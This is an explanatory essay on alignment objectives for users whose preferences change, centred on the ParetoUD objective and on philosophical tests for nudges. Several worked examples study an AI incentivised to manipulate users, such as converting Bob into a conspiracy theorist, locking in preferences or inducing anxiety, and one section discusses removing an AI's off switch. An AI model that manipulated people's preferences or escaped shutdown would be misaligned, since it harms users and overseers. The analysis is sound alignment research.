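# Pareto-style objectives for AI that serves people whose reward functions can differ and change

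## Why a changeable user makes an AI assistant's goal unclear

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Its standard methods model what a person wants and train a system to satisfy those wants, nearly always assuming that they don't change. But people's wants do change, and an assistant that someone consults every day may be one of the causes. It is then unclear whether the assistant should serve the wants the person started with, has now, or will end up with.

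Pareto-style objectives are one family of answers. They are named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who counted a change as a clear improvement only if it helped somebody and harmed nobody. These objectives apply the same test to the different people that one person might become. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called ParetoUD, which credits an AI only for outcomes that every such self rates at least as highly as what would happen if the AI did nothing. ParetoUD is based on a mathematical model of a user who can change.

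### Reward functions and policies

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the objective is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing that happens. Suppose Alice has a phone assistant that helps with dinner. Her reward function might give 4 to an evening when she cooks and 1 to an evening when she has a burger delivered.

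A policy is a rule for what the assistant does in every situation, such as suggesting a recipe every evening at six. If Alice cooks on three evenings out of four when she gets a suggestion, the average reward per evening under that policy is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25, and the policy's expected total reward over a week is 22.75. If she cooks only half the time without suggestions, the expected total is 17.5, so suggesting recipes is the better policy.

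The usual mathematical setting for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a single reward function. The process runs for H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, whose preferences change, which makes her harder to help. Worried about her health, she tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might even have caused this change, because soothing her worries brought more reward than continually encouraging her to eat well. The later Alice is content with the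 outcome, but her earlier self might be horrified by it. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025), a study of shifting moral preferences, raises the same question of which preferences an AI should follow when a person's preferences differ over time.

### A decision process in which the user can change

Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the states and actions of an MDP and adds a set, Θ, of selves that the person can be. Each self, θ, has its own reward function. The transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and next self, given the current state, current self and the AI's action. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both.

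A self in this sense is a cognitive state, meaning anything in the person's head that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs, moods and tastes. A person's reward function is defined as whatever the best available learning method would output if someone ran it on the person in their present state. By that standard, a hungry Alice and a well-fed Alice could count as two selves. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count hunger or a corrected belief as a change of reward function, but they doubt that any method can cleanly separate these from preferences.

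They consider only reachable selves, those the person has some chance of becoming under at least one policy. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each action affects the person. This generous assumption strengthens their case, because any difficulty that remains cannot be due to the AI's ignorance.

Each self also has a view about every event, including events that happen when the person has a different reward function. On Monday, Alice can judge what the assistant should do on Friday, when she will want a burger. A record of her satisfaction at each moment leaves that judgment out.

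### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A DR-MDP with one user, Bob, and an AI with two actions is enough to show the problem. At each step, the AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows the content, Bob is his influenced self at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his natural self. Nothing else changes. Bob's natural self scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. His influenced self scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100.

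Bob starts out natural. Over three steps the totals depend on who does the scoring:

| Policy | Natural self scores every step | Influenced self scores every step | Bob's self at each step scores that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracy content | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is best for every reachable self. If two selves disagree about how good a policy is but agree that no other policy is better, there is no ambiguity, and the AI could follow that policy. Kanwal and Tran (2026) observe in *Constructive Alignment* that when the selves don't agree on a best policy, alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which of the changing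 preferences should count.

The last column of the table follows one such decision, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. It scores each moment by the reward function the person has at that moment and adds up the scores:

$$R_{\theta_0}(e_0) + R_{\theta_1}(e_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(e_{H-1})$$

Here the steps are numbered from 0, and e stands for the state at a step, the AI's action and the state that follows. Under this objective, the AI converts Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wish, even though the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Natural Bob scores the first piece of conspiracy content at −100. By the second step he has become a conspiracy theorist, and he scores the next two pieces at 100 each. The total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

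Over two steps, conversion earns 0 and inaction earns 20. Over H steps, conversion earns 100H − 200 and inaction earns 10H, so conversion earns more for any horizon of three steps or longer, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. A theorem in the same paper extends this to a class of deterministic problems with two selves and a one-way change between them. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, an AI maximising real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. Bob's change is reversible, so the theorem does not strictly cover his case, but the arithmetic shows the same pattern. Designers also cannot rely on short horizons to prevent influence, because some kinds, such as clickbait, increase reward immediately.

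*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) raised a related worry before the DR-MDP was introduced. It studied agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends, and banking yields a reward of 10 while medicine yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. This lets the child influence what it learns and end up with the easier goal. Bob's AI goes further by changing the person who gives the answer.

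A defender of real-time reward could accept the result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more from conversion than he loses, so any objection is just squeamishness. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a life's value can be added up moment by moment, and that 100 points from one self weigh the same as 100 from another. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions, though Carroll and colleagues make the first one themselves.

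Scores alone cannot settle the conflict between natural Bob and influenced Bob. A critic of real-time reward might have natural Bob score the content lower, in proportion to what he stands to lose. For a horizon of 100 steps, he would have to score the first piece below −8,900 to prevent his conversion. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep countering each other indefinitely. Bob's case still won't persuade someone who believes that only the present self's experience matters.

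### Scoring everything by the first self

An obvious remedy is to take the scoring out of the AI's reach. The initial-reward objective judges every step by the self the person had at the start, θ₀, whatever happens to them later:

$$R_{\theta_0}(e_0) + R_{\theta_0}(e_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(e_{H-1})$$

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a forerunner of this idea, in which agents simulate the results of different policies and score them by the current or initial reward function, so they gain nothing by tampering with the function. This approach works for natural Bob. His initial reward function assigns 30 to inaction and −300 to conspiracy content, so the AI leaves him alone.

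Suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrived. His initial self is then the influenced one, which values a steady supply of conspiracy content at 300 and inaction at −300, so the AI keeps showing him the content. If a chance event returned Bob to his natural self and he wanted the content to stop, the AI would still show it and pull him back to his influenced self. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob what he wants may not help, because while he is influenced he will keep saying he wants more.

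Optimizing a person's initial reward function can also lead them to a different one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where each step is worth −10 under his later reward function.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give an idea of how lock-in might build up gradually. They simulated 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values and draws the user back towards it. Meanwhile the surrounding conditions drift, and users do better if their values keep up. For a single user under steady drift, they derive a lag of

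$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

times the speed of the drift, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the rate at which it updates its picture of the user, and w is the rate at which the user learns unaided. Their default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 put the user 40 steps behind, against 20 with no pull at all. As λ falls towards zero, which gives an assistant that never revises its first impression, the lag grows without limit.

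They also simulated a sudden shock. Users under a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, but those under a strong one (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, whose picture of them was still accurate. But the pull is an assumption of the model, so these results bear on how lock-in would unfold, not whether real assistants cause it.

### What counts as influence

Influence has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing, as their baseline. Under that policy, each sequence of selves the person could pass through has some probability. A policy influences the person's reward function if it changes any of those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive exactly when every policy that is best under it influences the reward function.

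Real-time reward gives the AI an influence incentive in Bob's case when the horizon is three steps or more. Initial reward gives it none if Bob starts out natural. If he starts out influenced, the best policy keeps him that way, whereas he would return to his natural self at the second step if the AI did nothing. Preventing a change therefore also counts as influence, so the definition covers lock-in.

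The definition applies whether the influence is good or bad. A tutoring program that gets a child to enjoy algebra influences the child just as the conspiracy feed influences Bob. The definition also covers accidental influence. Suppose that designers reward an AI purely for acting at random, and its random behaviour happens to change what the user wants. The objective creates an influence incentive even though it doesn't refer to the user. Earlier definitions, which depended on whether the AI could gain by controlling the reward function, would have classed this as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably harmless.

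Much depends on the baseline, and for some products it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In an example about a feed that can show clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Putting the self into the state

An ordinary MDP can include Bob's current self in the state and use a single reward function that takes it into account, but this doesn't settle what the AI should aim for. The function still has to assign a reward to showing conspiracy content to natural Bob. If that reward is the one natural Bob would give, the function is the same as real-time reward, and the AI converts him as before. If it is a different reward, someone has had to decide whose view to use.

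Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole histories of states, selves and actions, an ordinary MDP can represent that choice. The MDP's state includes the full history, and its reward is the chosen score, given at the end. The proof works for every scoring rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The mathematical structure of the case may not supply a reason either. Carroll and colleagues describe a second user, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer that can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. Tired Diana scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, and would want the nudges even for times when she is tired. Apart from the labels, this DR-MDP is the same as Bob's. Yet many people who would side with natural Bob would also side with energised Diana,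 and no rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores can agree with them in both cases. A fuller description might distinguish the cases, but Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard in practice to elicit everything that matters from the people concerned.

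## An objective that credits only what every self accepts

We can't tell from the scores alone which self to trust, so Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid that choice by requiring every self to accept what the AI does.

ParetoUD is meant to allow some influence, because changing the user can be the main purpose of products such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Constrained real-time reward, another of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been under inaction. A tutoring program that followed it could not get a child to enjoy algebra unless the child would have come to enjoy it anyway. ParetoUD would allow the program to do so, provided that every self the child could become, bored or keen, rates the results at least as highly as the results of no tutoring.

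### Unambiguous desirability

The first step compares a policy with inaction from each self's point of view. Take one self, θ, and let that self score everything that happens, including the steps at which the person is somebody else. The expected total under a policy π is

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(e_t)\right]$$

and the policy's gain for that self is the difference between this total and the total under inaction:

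$$G_\theta(\pi) = EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A policy has unambiguous desirability, or UD, if no self's gain is negative:

$$G_\theta(\pi) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Over three steps, always showing Bob conspiracy content has a gain of 600 for his influenced self and −330 for his natural self, so it fails. It would still fail if influenced Bob's gain were a million, because each self has a veto. UD removes the reward for conversion because natural Bob scores every step of every policy, including the steps after Bob has changed.

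Every reachable self can veto a policy, including selves that never come about. For example, Bob's conspiracy-theorist self can block a policy even though Bob never becomes a conspiracy theorist if the AI leaves him alone. An indifferent self does not block a policy, because a gain of zero is enough. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a test for nudges that requires the person to approve both before and after. UD extends this test to whole policies.

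According to Carroll and colleagues, each of the seven other objectives they compare can select a policy that fails UD, leaving at least one self worse off than if the system did not exist.

### Pareto efficiency

Inaction always has UD, because its gain is zero for every self. An AI could therefore satisfy UD by never doing anything, even when everyone would welcome its help. The second step is there to prevent this.

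A policy π with UD is Pareto efficient if there is no other policy π′ with UD for which

$$G_\theta(\pi') \ge G_\theta(\pi) \ \text{ for every } \theta, \quad \text{and} \quad G_\theta(\pi') > G_\theta(\pi) \ \text{ for at least one } \theta$$

ParetoUD is the objective of finding a policy that has both properties. Inaction lacks the second property if some other policy is better for at least one self and worse for none. If no such policy exists, inaction has both properties and the AI does nothing, as happens with Bob.

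Without UD, Pareto efficiency would not protect Bob. Always showing him conspiracy content is Pareto efficient, because no other policy is as good for his influenced self. When we test whether a policy with UD is Pareto efficient, it makes no difference whether we compare it with all policies or only with those that have UD. Any policy that is better for one self and worse for none also gives every self a gain of zero or more, so it has UD too.

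At least one policy always meets both conditions, at least in a finite problem. Take the policy with UD whose gains add up to the largest total. Any policy that was better for one self and worse for none would have a larger total still, so there cannot be one. Carroll and colleagues use this fact to write ParetoUD as a single maximisation:

$$\max_\pi \; PE(\pi) + \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{I}\big(EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big)$$

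PE is 1 if the policy is Pareto efficient and 0 otherwise, and each term in the sum is 1 if that self accepts the policy. With n selves the maximum is n + 1, and only ParetoUD policies reach it. A score of n is much less informative, because inaction scores n when better policies are available, and so does an efficient policy that harms one self.

Both conditions depend on which selves are in Θ. People may aspire to be someone they can never become, such as a fully informed and perfectly calm version of themselves. Adding such a self makes UD harder to satisfy, because one more self has to accept the policy, but it makes Pareto efficiency easier to satisfy, because a rival policy has to do at least as well for one more self.

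### Taylor's choice of career

In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, ParetoUD leads to inaction. They add one in which it leads the AI to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. In a single step, the AI can convince Taylor to become a cook, convince Taylor to become a teacher, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Taylor's three possible selves rank the outcomes as follows:

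| | Becoming a cook | Becoming a teacher | Staying stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck self | Joint best | Joint best | Worst |
| Cook self | Best | Second | Worst |
| Teacher self | Second | Best | Worst |

No policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every self would rather see Taylor in either career than stuck. Both ways of pushing Taylor have UD, and switching from one to the other can't benefit one self without harming another, so both are Pareto efficient. Inaction also has UD but isn't efficient. In the formula above, each push scores 4 and inaction scores 3.

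Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as acting on "aspirations which are consistent across" selves. Taylor's selves disagree about the career but share the aspiration to get unstuck, and the AI can help with that even if Taylor alone would have managed it much later or never. Diana's selves share no such aspiration, and the tired one vetoes any nudge, so an AI following ParetoUD leaves her on the couch.

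Taylor's case shows that ParetoUD doesn't always lead to inaction, but it is no evidence that ParetoUD does better than simpler objectives. Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring policies by Taylor's initial self, or by Taylor's self at each moment, leads to the same two policies as ParetoUD.

ParetoUD also leaves open which career Taylor ends up with. Carroll and colleagues allow the designer to break such ties arbitrarily, so the order of the actions in a software library could determine whether Taylor becomes a cook or a teacher. Asking Taylor wouldn't settle the choice, because the stuck self rates the careers equally and the later self would be glad to have whichever career resulted. A company that owned a chain of cookery schools could break every such tie in favour of cooking and still comply with ParetoUD.

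The tie-break can also decide how the selves share the benefits. Suppose one policy gives two selves gains of 10 and 0, and another gives them 5 and 5. Both can be Pareto efficient, and a designer may pick the unequal one without giving a reason. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future work could divide the gains fairly by using social choice functions, which are rules for combining the preferences of several people. They also briefly considered using these rules as objectives on their own, without UD, and doubted that this would control influence any better than the objectives they had already compared. The rules are safer as a tie-break, because a tie-break can choose only among policies that every self already accepts.

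### Why the selves need no common scale

Both steps compare a self's total under one policy with the same self's total under another, never with a different self's total. If a self multiplies all its scores by a positive number a and adds a constant b to each, its gain changes from G to aG, because b adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. The gain keeps its sign, and the policies keep their order. A self that scores out of 1,000 therefore has no more influence than one that scores out of 10.

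Real-time reward lacks this property. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person has a low-scoring self and a high-scoring self. The low-scoring self gives 5 to inaction by the AI and 0 to being influenced, while the high-scoring self gives 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Influence makes the person the high-scoring self at the next step, and inaction returns them to the low-scoring self.

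Over three steps, starting from the low-scoring self, inaction earns a real-time reward of 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so an AI maximising real-time reward does that, against the wishes of both selves. The policy's gain is −10 for each self, so UD rules it out. Subtracting 20 from all the high-scoring self's numbers changes nobody's preferences, but an AI maximising real-time reward would then do nothing. Under ParetoUD, the AI does nothing in either case.

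Because scale doesn't matter, a veto at −1 has the same effect as one at −8,900, so Bob's two selves would also gain nothing by assigning more extreme values than each other.

The same cancellation has a worrying side, which Carroll and colleagues show with another example, one they admit is implausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores drinking one unit at −1. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he raises his target to three. Since he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, he then drinks two. His original self would score that at 0, an improvement, but the anxious Charlie who lives with the result scores it at −5.

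Making Charlie anxious is still a ParetoUD policy, whereas optimizing real-time reward would mean leaving him alone. Anxious Charlie would be no happier drinking one unit, so by his standards the AI has not made things worse. His anxiety lowers his score for both policies equally, so it doesn't affect the gain. UD therefore doesn't protect people from becoming unhappier selves, as long as those selves don't prefer the results of inaction. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as hard to assess and suggest extending the model so that a reward function can score the change from one self to another, which would let Charlie object to becoming anxious.

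Scale can also matter again when somebody breaks a tie. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Taylor's selves gives 2 to a favourite career, 1 to a second choice and 0 to staying stuck. The gains add up to 5 for cooking and 5 for teaching. If the teacher self used numbers ten times as large, the sums would be 14 and 23, and teaching would win although no self's preferences had changed. Minimising the largest regret of any self, another rule that Carroll and colleagues considered, has the same weakness.

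Multiplying the gains together avoids this dependence on scale, because rescaling one self's rewards multiplies every option's product by the same number. With the original numbers, the product is 4 for cooking, 4 for teaching and 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 for a coin toss between them, so this tie-break would lead to choosing Taylor's career at random.

### Individual rationality

The idea behind UD comes from game theory, where an arrangement is "individually rational" if nobody involved would do better by staying out of it. Economists apply this condition to mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's stated preferences into a joint decision and perhaps payments. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls a mechanism individually rational if its players always get a utility of zero or more.

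One of Nisan's examples is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If one bidder values a painting at 10 and another values it at 7, and both bid those amounts, the first pays 7 and gains 3. The other pays nothing and gains nothing. Neither would have done better by not taking part. *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter on the same subject, gives a counterexample in which losing bidders would have to pay a large sum, so they would not take part.

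In UD, the selves are like the bidders, and inaction is like staying at home. The analogy is imperfect. Selves, unlike bidders, can't leave if they dislike the rules, and many of the selves in Θ will never exist, so somebody has to make the comparison for them.

Bidders can also lie, and so could selves if the AI had to learn their reward functions by asking. If Taylor's cook self falsely reported that teaching was worse than staying stuck, teaching would fail UD and the AI would have to push Taylor into cooking. A self gains nothing by exaggerating all its rewards by the same factor, but it can gain a lot by misreporting where inaction ranks. ParetoUD lacks the condition that mechanism designers impose to prevent this, incentive compatibility, under which nobody benefits from misreporting.

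The selves may also disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) studies an AI that acts over time for several people with different beliefs. Maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities is generally not Pareto optimal for them. Each would prefer an AI that gives more weight to the people whose predictions come true, much as if they had bet against one another.

ParetoUD avoids this complication by calculating every self's expected total from the AI's forecast of how the world and the person will change. But a self may not share that forecast. Influenced Bob, for example, could have a positive gain from a policy by the AI's forecast and still think the policy terrible by his own. ParetoUD therefore counts a self as accepting a policy if the self would accept it when trusting the AI's predictions.

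### Gains on average and losses in fact

Carroll and colleagues write that ParetoUD guarantees "no harm to any 'self' by construction". But this guarantee concerns expected totals, which game theorists distinguish from what actually happens. *Mechanism Design* separates "ex post" individual rationality, which protects people once everyone's preferences are known, from "ex interim" individual rationality, which may leave someone worse off "in the end, but not in expectation". Even the ex post version averages over any lottery the mechanism runs.

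The cases below follow from the definitions of UD and Pareto efficiency but do not appear in the paper by Carroll and colleagues. Maya could become a musical self or an athletic self, and an AI can enrol her in a piano course or a running course. She has time for only one. The gains are:

| Policy | Musical Maya | Athletic Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Piano course | +3 | −1 |
| Running course | −1 | +3 |
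| Fair coin toss between them | +1 | +1 |

Each course fails UD, because one self would rather the AI did nothing. The coin toss passes, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 for each self. But once the coin has landed, the AI enrols Maya in a course that fails UD, and one of her selves ends up a point worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

The coin can be biased. If the piano course comes up with probability p, the expected gains are 4p − 1 for musical Maya and 3 − 4p for athletic Maya, so any p from 1/4 to 3/4 passes. All these policies are Pareto efficient, because raising p helps musical Maya only at athletic Maya's expense. At p = 3/4, musical Maya expects to gain 2 and athletic Maya nothing. The policy still satisfies ParetoUD, even though athletic Maya has a 3/4 chance of ending up worse off.

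Uncertainty about how a person will respond to the AI can have the same effect as a coin flip, so the problem can also arise for systems that don't act at random. A designer could require every possible result to be acceptable to every self. In Maya's case that would leave only inaction, and both selves would give up an expected gain of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Some people would accept that trade, especially if the loss were irreversible, but they can't choose it under UD as defined.

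### Plans that pass only as a whole

Now suppose that Maya has time for both courses, one after the other, and that their gains add up. Each self then gains 3 − 1 = 2. This plan has UD and is better for both selves than a fair coin toss. It is also Pareto efficient, so an AI following ParetoUD could choose it and begin with the piano course.

Once that course is over, the AI may plan again. If it treats the present as a new starting point, the baseline becomes doing nothing from now on. Musical Maya vetoes the running course because it has a gain of −1 for her relative to this baseline, so the AI stops. The final gains are +3 for musical Maya and −1 for athletic Maya, which leaves athletic Maya worse off than if the AI had never acted. Each decision satisfied ParetoUD when the AI made it, but together they form a policy that fails it.

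In a general discussion of replanning, Carroll and colleagues note that a horizon of H steps can mean either that the whole process ends after H steps or that a system which keeps running looks H steps ahead each time it plans. In their example, an agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step by staying put, or a larger one-off reward by leaving for a place with no further rewards. With a fixed end date, the agent stays until the last step and then leaves, but if it keeps looking two or more steps ahead, it always plans to leave later and never does.

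They also recomputed their main examples with replanning, and ParetoUD's recommendations stayed the same. This is weak reassurance, because in every case except Charlie's, ParetoUD recommended doing nothing, so the AI had no plan to abandon partway.

One remedy is for the AI to commit to both courses at the start and complete them, whatever musical Maya thinks after the first. Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI can commit to a plan more credibly than people can, since people often need somebody else to hold them to their intentions. They add that this requires the person to be unable to switch the AI off. Musical Maya would have a reason to switch it off, because stopping after the piano course leaves her with 3 instead of 2. Removing the off switch would protect athletic Maya, but it would also remove an important safeguard against the many other things that can go wrong with an AI.

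If the switch stays, the AI can at least include it in the calculation. Suppose someone stops the AI after the piano course with probability q. The expected gains are then 2 + q for musical Maya and 2 − 3q for athletic Maya, so the plan passes as long as q is no more than 2/3. If q is 1/2, athletic Maya has an expected gain of 0.5 but an even chance of losing a point.

The other remedy is to keep the original baseline. The AI can replan at any time, but it judges each plan together with everything it has already done, and compares the whole with inaction from the beginning. After the piano course, stopping has gains of +3 and −1 and fails, while going on to the running course has gains of +2 and +2 and passes, so the AI goes on. Unlike a rigid commitment, this lets the AI change its plan if, say, Maya injures her knee.

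An AI that keeps the original baseline must also remember the original odds. If Maya had time for only one course and the coin had landed on piano, no remaining plan would give athletic Maya a total of zero or more. The AI could justify its actions only by continuing to count the running course she might have had. The longer the AI operates, the more it also has to guess about how her life would have gone if it had never done anything.

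## Philosophical and economic arguments for agreement before and after a change

A debate about nudges produced a test much like ParetoUD's requirement that every self accept what the AI does. A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people towards one option while leaving the others open, for example by listing the salads first on a cafeteria menu. Philosophers in that debate asked whose approval counts when a nudge changes what the person wants. Economists had already been asking for decades how to measure people's welfare when their tastes change.

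### Better off, as judged by themselves

In a 2008 book that popularised nudges, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. In one of his cases, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders. Luke wanted to take the pills all along and is glad of the reminders.

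The test is harder to apply when the nudge shapes the preference. Suppose Mary would prefer whichever of two health plans was her default, a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. Sunstein accepts that his test can't be used to choose between these two defaults, although it would still rule out a plan that Mary disliked once she had it. He would choose between them by looking directly at her welfare.

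The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised a more serious objection, about experiences that transform a person's values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates it with someone who prefers being childless but would come to love an adopted child. If the government nudges this person into adopting, the new parent will be delighted, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the parent's values. By the same standard, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be legitimate, since he would approve afterwards.

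Pettigrew adds a case adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. But the fact that she will later be glad of her choice is a bad reason to become pregnant now.

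In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) describe the test as indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whatever they choose. They think a direct appeal to welfare might settle some of these cases, but they see serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

### Asking twice

A natural repair is to ask the person both before and after the nudge. The person who prefers to have no children would object beforehand, and so would Deborah. But Pettigrew thinks that this version of the test fails too, and he gives a second adoption case to show why. The table gives his illustrative numbers for both cases:

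| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both cases, a person who doesn't adopt keeps the values they started with. In Unhappy Parent, the person prefers parenthood before adopting, by 128 to 120, and still prefers it afterwards, by 12 to 8. They would therefore approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it. But the nudge takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew thinks it would be better for them to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

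He keeps the two questions but changes how the person answers them. He calls the numbers in the table local utilities, which represent what a person values at one time. He argues that people should decide on behalf of their past, present and future selves, and so should use global utilities. The global utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the local utilities the person has at different times while living through that outcome.

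Suppose that before adopting, the person gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self. For Happy Parent, the global utility of parenthood is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38$$

A child-free life gets 12, because the person would value it at 12 throughout. For Unhappy Parent, the global utility of parenthood is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99$$

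against 120 for a child-free life. Under Pettigrew's test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. The nudge passes for Happy Parent, provided that the new parent gives their present self more weight than their past self, and it fails for Unhappy Parent.

The exact weights hardly matter here. Before adopting, Happy Parent favours the nudge if the future self gets more than 1/30 of the weight, and Unhappy Parent opposes it if the future self gets more than 2/29, or about 7%. The scale of the utilities matters much more. If Unhappy Parent's later self expressed the same preference as 1,200 to 800 instead of 12 to 8, the global utility of parenthood would rise from 99 to 396 and the nudge would pass.

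The result for Happy Parent is also awkward, because Pettigrew introduced that nudge as one that seems plainly illegitimate, yet it passes his own test. His defence would be that the weights belong to the person, who may give very little weight to a future self they don't recognise. A nudger therefore has to find out what the weights are or, if the person hasn't set any, have strong evidence of how they would set them.

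Some nudgers might want to fill that gap with their own idea of what the person should want. Pettigrew rejects this because it would give a government power over its citizens' aims, and he compares it to party political propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same worry might apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. UD has no safeguard against this, so when Taylor has no preference between cooking and teaching, an AI following ParetoUD may decide which of the two Taylor will come to love.

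### How UD differs from Pettigrew's test

Carroll and colleagues see UD as an extension of Pettigrew's test. They mention in a footnote that he uses global utilities, but neither they nor Pettigrew works out how much this matters. Applied to his numbers, UD reverses both of his verdicts.

Suppose an AI can either nudge the person into adopting or do nothing, in which case they stay child-free. For Happy Parent, the nudge has a gain of 8 − 12 = −4 for the earlier self and 128 − 4 = 124 for the later one, so the earlier self vetoes it. For Unhappy Parent, the gains are 8 and 4, so the nudge has UD. Inaction is worse for both selves, so it isn't Pareto efficient, and ParetoUD requires the AI to give the nudge that Pettigrew considers illegitimate.

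The verdicts differ because under UD each self compares the two lives by its own standards, while Pettigrew has each life valued by the selves who would live it and then compares the results. His method accounts for Unhappy Parent ending up in a life they barely value, but it requires a common scale for the selves. UD works without one, but it can't account for the drop from 120 to 12, just as it didn't account for anxious Charlie's misery.

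For a single nudge with one self before and one after, UD amounts to asking twice with local utilities, which is the version Pettigrew rejects. It would match his own test only if each self's reward function already took the person's other selves into account. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people's reward functions may do this to some extent. For instance, Bob's initial scores might already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. But a reward function in a DR-MDP scores the state of the world and the AI's action, and cannot refer directly to who the person has become. This is not a problem in the adoption cases, because the presence of a child shows which self is present, so Happy Parent could score parenthood at 38 from the start. In other cases the state may not show which self is present.

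The tests also differ in which selves' judgments count. Pettigrew's test uses the person's judgments before and after the nudge, while UD uses those of every reachable self, including selves that only some other policy would produce. Pettigrew also lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, whereas under UD such a self has the same veto as any other.

Finally, Thaler and Sunstein's test, as Pettigrew interprets it, depends on what people would say if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. Applying it requires deciding what counts as irrational. Suppose a nudge would raise someone's pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. If the person cares little about their retired self, whether the nudge passes may depend on whether such indifference is irrational, and experts disagree about that. UD mostly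 avoids this dispute because it takes the selves' values as they are, although the AI supplies the forecasts.

### Economists on changing tastes

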